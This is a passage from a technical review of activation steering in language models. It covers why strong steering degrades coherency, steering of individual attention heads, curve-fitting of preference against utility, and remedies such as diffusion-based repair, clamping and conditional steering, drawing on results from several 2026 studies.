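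Perplexity only partly reflected the difference between the two steering directions. Izawa and colleagues measured it by having the unsteered model score the steered text. On Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, so it did not show that coherency collapsed much sooner under amplification. On Llama, perplexity rose markedly under amplification and roughly followed the loss of coherency.

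Other standard tests were no better at detecting the loss of coherency. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within half a percent for every trait except making things up, even at steering strengths that made the answers incoherent. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is evidently much easier for a model than writing a paragraph. Scores on a test of following instructions fell slightly, but only after coherency had dropped.

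### Steering three attention heads

Most experiments add the vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream carries information about facts, grammar and subject as well as style, and Izawa and colleagues suspected that changing all of it at once causes much of the damage, so they looked for the components where the traits arise. Each layer has a few dozen attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one.

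They built a separate vector for each head and scored the head by how strongly its output pointed in the direction of the whole layer's vector. In both models, the same three heads in one layer scored highest for all six traits.

The researchers compared places to steer by how well each one controlled a trait while coherency stayed at 80 or higher. Steering only the three heads was best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The table shows the scores for helplessness on Llama, with higher scores meaning better control. To test suppression, the researchers first prompted the model to act helpless so that there was helplessness to remove.

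| Where the vector is added | Amplifying | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, at the end of a layer | 40.4 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream, straight after attention | 45.6 | 94.1 |
| Output of the attention part | 50.6 | 95.3 |
| Three selected heads | 53.8 | 99.4 |

For suppression, most of the gain came from adding the vector right after attention rather than at the end of a layer. Selecting individual heads added only the last few points. Amplification scored much lower at every location, which again suggests that removing an unusual trait is easier than adding one.

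Izawa and colleagues also switched off high-scoring heads in Qwen by setting their output to zero while a prompt asked for the trait. The trait scores fell sharply, but coherency and MMLU stayed stable. Switching off random heads had no such effect on the traits. Removing a trait this way avoids having to choose a steering strength that might be too high, because the output is always set to zero. However, the heads seem to control several styles, so a developer who switched them off to prevent malice would probably lose humour and passion as well.

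Two larger models of different designs also had heads of this kind, but spread over several layers. That would make them harder to isolate.

### Steering against a concept

Researchers can steer towards a concept and then test whether a second intervention cancels it, instead of removing a trait that a prompt has introduced. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steerable by Design* with Mancelle-3B, a model they had trained from the beginning to take instructions about style and content through a separate channel. During training, that channel listed features that the next stretch of text would or would not have, and the generated text could not alter the list.

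They count a removal as successful only if the concept disappears and the reply is still usable. This standard makes sense for any removal method, because a program can remove every concept by producing nonsense.

Prompts designed to cancel the concept failed almost completely. Mancelle-3B kept 92 percent of its concept score after an automated search for such prompts. Vectors added to the residual stream were much more effective, weakening the concept about as much as in ordinary models steered after training. These vectors bypass the protected channel because they change the activations after the model has processed its instructions. A vector may therefore suppress an attribute that a prompt barely affects.

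Without an opponent, difference-of-means steering did poorly in the same study. Castillo and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, an open model of similar size, towards 100 concepts at 12 strengths. A language model scored each reply on whether it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. The steered model came close to Mancelle-3B's concept scores only at strengths where the quality of the replies collapsed. These results are for injecting concepts, a task on which Macocco and colleagues also found steering worse than prompting.

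### Studies with small losses

The 15 percent rise in perplexity in *VISPA* looks good compared with these results. The steering was deliberately gentle. For each input, the default method makes the smallest addition to the activations that lets a linear classifier detect the wanted value with a set confidence. The researchers tuned that confidence for 21 of their 31 values to balance expression of the value against fluency. They steered in 16 layers, across which small additions can accumulate.

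Their counts of broken text are less reassuring than the perplexity. They compared the default method with a difference of means and with a version that uses the main direction of variation among the differences.

| Steering method | Average length | Repetition (%) | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient push (default) | 131.1 | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| Main direction of variation | 103.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
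| Difference of means | 43.1 | 15.3 | 11.9 |

The default method produced almost no gibberish but a lot of repetition, which lowers perplexity and may have kept its rise to 15 percent. Without matching rates for unsteered text, it is unclear how much of the repetition came from steering. Steering with the difference of means, at a strength of 0.5 for most values, produced much shorter texts and the most gibberish. The gibberish rate also varied by value, from 0 percent for spirituality to 11.8 percent for truthfulness, averaged over the methods and models.

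The success rates in *VISPA* and these measures of damage come from different texts. The steered model writes six comments, each from the viewpoint of a different value, and a second model combines them into an answer. When Llama 3 8B did both jobs, the share of relevant values that the answer covered rose from 18.9 percent without the comments to 30.7 percent with the default method. It reached 34.1 percent with the difference of means, despite the gibberish. The second model could apparently extract the viewpoint from a damaged comment and express it clearly. This is a practical way to protect the final text, but it makes a fluent answer weak evidence about the steering itself.

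Steering caused only a small loss of fluency in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, which is unsurprising because it also had little effect on the text. The steering vectors had length 1 and were added at a strength of 26, about 15 percent of the activation's own length. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on the target value. Steered answers won 55.2 percent of comparisons with simple steering and 56.8 percent with steering corrected for overlap between the vectors, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

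The same study tested whether a prompt asking the model to emphasise the target value could do some of the steering. In the table, the net effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three, so a method scores higher if it raises the target value without raising the others. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Net effect (points) | Median perplexity | Fluency |
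|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Prompt | 17.1 | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Corrected steering, strength 26 | 12.9 | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Prompt and steering, strength 13 | 27.7 | 2.49 | 3.99 |
| Prompt and steering, strength 26 | 37.3 | 2.79 | 4.01 |

Adding the prompt and halving the steering strength more than doubled the net effect of steering, with practically the same perplexity and fluency. Braun and colleagues had found the same advantage for sentiment. The prompt alone did at least as well as steering alone, and its effect on perplexity may be even smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers sampled the prompted answers at random, which tends to raise perplexity, but always chose the most likely token for the steered ones.

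However, prompts are harder to adjust by degrees than vectors, whose strength a developer can raise or lower directly. On a set of 50 questions, three wordings of the same request gave net effects of 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 points, and a developer could not have told from the wording which would be strongest. When the prompt was combined with the vector at its full strength of 26, perplexity was 27 percent above the unsteered level, but the fluency rating was no lower than for steering alone, which had less than half the effect.

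## Why strong steering damages text and how the damage is limited

Steered text usually holds up at low strengths, then starts to include invented facts, and finally repeats itself or falls apart. The leading explanation for the collapse concerns where the push takes the model's activations. It has three premises:

1. Ordinary inputs produce activations in a limited region of activation space, the usual range (called the activation manifold in the literature).
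2. Training has adjusted the later layers to turn activations from this region into sensible predictions, but not activations from elsewhere.
3. A large enough push in a fixed direction moves an activation out of the region.

If all three premises hold, strong steering should damage text whatever the concept is. The second premise is the weakest, because a network can produce sensible outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. Later layers might still work well on activations far outside the region, at least in some directions.

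Another explanation is that strong steering may damage text by weakening the other information in the activation, even if later layers handle unusual activations well. In most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Adding a steering vector of (12, 0) changes it to (15, 4), which has a length of 15.5. When a layer rescales each activation to a length of 1, the second number is 0.8 without steering and 0.26 with it. If that number represented the subject of the sentence, the subject would have about a third of its former weight. This explanation and the previous one could both be true.

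### Separating preference from utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the usual-range explanation into a formula. They first needed separate measures of how far a model leans towards a concept, which they call preference, and how well it does the task regardless of the concept, which they call utility. For each question they take two ready-made answers that differ in the concept, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

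preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. Preference is ln 3, or 1.10, and utility is ln(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference doubles to 2.20 and utility falls to −3.89. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.)

Xu and colleagues assume that preference and utility are independent, so that P₊ is the probability of a good answer multiplied by the probability of a positive one. The equation holds for any two positive numbers, because each equals their sum multiplied by its share of that sum. But the sum of the two answers' probabilities may not measure utility, because it covers only two of the countless good reviews a model can write.

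For example, suppose half of a model's reviews are positive. The scathing review makes up 3 percent of the negative ones and the glowing review 1 percent of the positive ones, so their probabilities sum to 0.02. If steering makes every review positive and changes nothing else, the sum drops to 0.01, although the reviews are as fluent as before. If the two percentages were swapped, the same steering would appear to improve utility.

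Xu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions about psychopathic traits, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They varied the strength of steering vectors, of changes to one layer's weights, and of LoRA, which builds a weight change from two small matrices to reduce the number of values to train. All three methods produced similar curves for preference and utility. Preference rose in a nearly straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides before levelling off.

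### A formula for the decline

To account for these shapes, Xu and colleagues introduce a decay function D(m), where *m* is the steering strength. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how reliably the later layers can still process the activation. For positive strengths,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the usual range, L₊ sets how far it can move from there before D falls much, and p₊ sets how steeply D then falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. L₊ is large if the steering vector points along the usual range and small if it points across it, so two vectors can do different amounts of damage at the same strength.

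In *Genesis Steering* (2026), vectors built from different selections of 128 training examples produced between 0 and 21 percent degenerate responses at the highest strength. The vector with the strongest effect on behaviour produced none. The damage therefore seems to depend on the vector's direction as well as the steering strength, unless the vectors also differed in length.

The two fitted curves are

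preference = (α_p m + β_p) D_p(m) + b_p

utility = β_u D_u(m) + b_u

where D_p and D_u are versions of D with separate constants. The term α_p m makes preference grow with the strength as long as D_p stays near 1. Utility has no such term, because Xu and colleagues assume that pushing along a concept's direction has no direct effect on utility. In their formula, steering changes utility only through the decay.

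As an example with invented constants, let D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/4) in both curves, and let preference be 2mD(m). The last column gives the positive answer's share of the two answers' total probability, computed from preference.

| Strength *m* | D(m) | Preference | Share of positive answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 88 |
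| 4 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 83 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 72 |

Preference peaks at *m* = 2, where D, the decaying term in utility, has already halved. At *m* = 1, preference is 80 percent of its peak and D is still 0.80. At *m* = 4, preference is the same as at *m* = 1, but D has fallen to 0.20. A developer who keeps raising the strength because the concept seems too weak could end up with worse text and less of the concept.

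### What a good fit proves

The curves fit the measurements closely. R², the share of the variation a curve accounts for, was mostly above 0.95 for preference and never below 0.96 for utility. This held for weight updates, LoRA and vectors.

However, the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, enough to match many smooth shapes. Preference rises and then falls when p₊ = 1, as in the table, levels off when p₊ = 0.5, and keeps rising when p₊ is smaller. The researchers also infer D from the same scores it is meant to explain, rather than from a measurement of how far an activation is from the usual range. If the vector drowned out other information, utility could decline just as smoothly. If a single departure from the usual range harmed both preference and utility, one D should be enough for both curves.

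As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them unchanged to test questions. For steering vectors, the utility curves still had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases, so the decline is regular enough to predict. For weight updates and LoRA, the preference curves on AxBench failed in seven of eight cases, with negative R² values (worse than always predicting the average) as low as −12.03. One reason may be that a vector pushes every activation in the same direction, as in the formula, whereas a weight change pushes in a direction that depends on the input.

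### Returning activations to the usual range

A more direct test is to move steered activations back into the usual range and check whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it on a billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models processing web text, mixing each activation with random noise that the diffusion model learned to remove.

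To repair a steered activation, the program mixes it half and half with noise, and a diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides small irregularities but not the larger change made by steering. Since the diffusion model was trained only on ordinary activations, the result should be an ordinary activation that still carries the concept. The repair also does slight harm, raising Llama 8B's loss on unsteered text by 0.05, or about 5 percent higher perplexity if the loss is in natural logarithms.

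A repair that only weakened the steering would also make text more fluent, so fluency should be compared at equal concept strength. In such comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that the repair made text more fluent when steering sentiment, three personality traits and 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. In the sentiment tests on the smaller Llama model, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Diffusion models that had learned the distribution of activations better also produced better steered text. Both results are expected if strong steering damages text by pushing activations outside their usual range, though a better diffusion model may also preserve more of the original sentence.

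The sentiment tests used neutral prompts from the DExperts benchmark and steered towards both positive and negative text. After "as a young child,", ordinary steering produced "I was a very good student" three times in a row. With the repair, and with steering a third stronger, the model wrote about being fascinated by the story of a girl born with a disability. The two settings had the same average fluency score, but that score was based on how probable the text was, so it favored repetition. The improvement may therefore be larger than the scores indicate.

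The repair reduces the damage from strong steering but doesn't eliminate it. When steering toward an "evil" personality, it allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100. All of these tests added an attribute, and none measured diversity.

The repair also treats each token's activation separately, so it can turn an unusual activation into one that is common but wrong for the sentence. It is unlikely to prevent the invented facts that appear at moderate steering strengths. For example, if the source says the airline was criticised, "The airline was praised" is false, but it is an ordinary sentence and its activations are probably ordinary too.

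*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds a similar filter into the language model itself. Some layers keep only the largest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard components that steering adds from outside the usual range. As the researchers injected concepts more strongly, fluency fell more slowly than in an ordinary model, and the highest concept score was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model. They say only that leaving the usual range may cause the damage.

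### Steering along a curve

If the usual range of activations is curved, even a short push in a straight line can move an activation out of it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers lie around a ring. If the ring had a radius of 1 and the days were evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

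The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. The most likely answer went through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

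Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the total deviation, over the whole path, of the model's output probabilities from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones. When they started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, the paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line does.

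This is the clearest support for the premise that later layers work best on activations from the usual range, because both paths start and end at ordinary activations and differ only in between. The damage here is also unlikely to come from a vector obscuring other information, since points between two ordinary activations contain no unusually large component.

The method is harder to apply to tone than to weekdays, which have a known order and can be given as one-word answers. A curve for sentiment would require texts graded from gloomy to cheerful, and ordinary texts across that range may not form a simple curve. The experiments did not remove an attribute from prose or measure the perplexity or diversity of generated text.

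### Rescaling, clamping and skipping tokens

Simple arithmetic can also limit how far a push goes. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined three corrections while steering with features from a sparse autoencoder:

- Rescaling shrinks or stretches the steered activation to its original length.
- Clamping limits how far the activation can lie along the steering direction.
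- A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already occurred less likely.

Suppose steering adds 6 to the first number of an activation, moving it from (3, 4) to (9, 4). Rescaling the result to the original length of 5 gives about (4.6, 2.0), which roughly halves the second number even though it has nothing to do with the concept. Clamping the first number at 5 instead gives (5, 4) and leaves the second unchanged. When a developer subtracts a vector to remove an attribute, a lower limit of 0 keeps the activation's component along that direction from becoming negative.

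On a toxicity task with Gemma 2 2B, the three corrections together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The researchers say the corrections keep activations in their usual range, but they did not test each one separately. The repetition penalty reduces repetition whether or not activations are in that range. Clamping may have weakened the steering, and the comparison does not report how much toxicity remained.

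With these corrections in place, Eshraghi and colleagues asked whether every token needs to be steered. Their program steers each token independently with a fixed probability. The table's two columns show the average change in a classifier's probability on Gemma 2 2B, one for removing toxicity from continuations of toxic prompts and the other for adding fear to continuations of neutral ones.

| Chance of steering each token (%) | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
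|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 70 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 90 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90 percent of the toxicity reduction in the bottom row, but only 43 percent of the increase in fear. Removing toxicity therefore required steering far fewer tokens than adding fear did, perhaps because harmless text can be about anything. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens gave more than 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them.

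Steering fewer tokens also damaged the text less. On the toxicity task, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. The benefit is smaller for injecting fear, because the best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. The study did not measure diversity between texts.

### Steering to a target

Conditional steering applies no push to tokens that already have the desired attribute. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) also adjust the size of the push for the remaining tokens. A linear classifier sets a threshold along the steering direction. One of their methods moves every activation below the threshold to the same target, and the other reflects it across the threshold. The table shows three positions along the direction, with a threshold of 2.

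| Before steering | Fixed push of 4 | Target of 5 | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed push leaves the lowest activation below the threshold and moves the highest, which needed no correction, further out.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. This counts as removal in the sense that a prompt had introduced the unwanted trait. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

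| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, reflection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Both new methods produced more coherent text than the fixed push when steering toward compassion, though the text was slightly less compassionate, and neither was more coherent when steering toward honesty. The researchers chose settings that kept at least about 90 percent of the original coherence, so large differences in coherence were unlikely.

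The advantage was clearer in longer conversations. In ten-turn emotional support conversations, coherence declined with the fixed push but not with the other two methods. The model also repeated the most sentences and four-token sequences from its earlier turns with the fixed push, and the fewest with reflection. These repetition scores measure variety within a conversation, not between separate answers.

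Methods that steer only some tokens can steer the wrong ones. On Llama, activations from neutral questions often fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target method pushed them even though they contained nothing dishonest, which lowered its scores on general benchmarks. Reflection did less harm because it moves an activation just below the threshold only slightly.

The best targets are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the usual-range explanation. The honesty target lay 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, and the compassion target lay 24 above the average compassionate one, yet the answers stayed largely coherent. The targets are less extreme than they sound, because these standard deviations describe averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Still, text evidently stays coherent under much larger departures from the usual range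 in some directions than in others.

### Training the intervention to preserve both answers

The SPLIT objective of Xu and colleagues deals with the damage while the vector or weight change is still in training. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the positive and negative answers, meaning the negative logarithms of their probabilities, training minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves utility as the researchers define it. The last term rewards a stronger preference, measured as L₋ − L₊, until it reaches θ, and has no effect beyond that. The objective does not refer to the usual range, so a good result would not confirm that explanation.

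On AxBench, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and instruction following. For vectors on Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.85 for the concept, compared with 1.70 for RePS, an earlier training objective. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low, was 1.65 for SPLIT and 1.56 for RePS. SPLIT had the best harmonic mean in four of the six combinations of model and intervention, while RePS was slightly ahead for weight changes and LoRA on Gemma. The published scores don't list fluency separately, so some of the gain may come from the stronger concept. These tests injected concepts and did not measure diversity.

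Some remedies could also reduce diversity. Moving every activation below a threshold to the same target removes the differences between them along that direction, and the diffusion model may replace rare activations with common ones. Comparing many outputs for the same prompt, with and without each remedy, would test this.

### Damage that builds up over long texts

In long texts, the model's damaged output also becomes part of its input. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had a model write long sequences of passages that were meant to follow a planned course on the Beaufort scale of wind strength. A judge flagged 50 percent of the passages as degenerate without steering, 65 percent with constant steering and 58 percent with steering that adapted to the text. Prompting had the lowest rate, at 44 percent, but the prompted passages followed the plan only weakly.

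Half the passages were degenerate before any steering, so pushing activations out of their usual range can't be the only cause. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to detect degenerate passages from the model's activations. When the preceding text was already damaged, discarding a flagged passage and generating a new one improved results by 15 percent. Steering only when the classifier detected a problem worked about as well, while steering all the time was no better than doing nothing.
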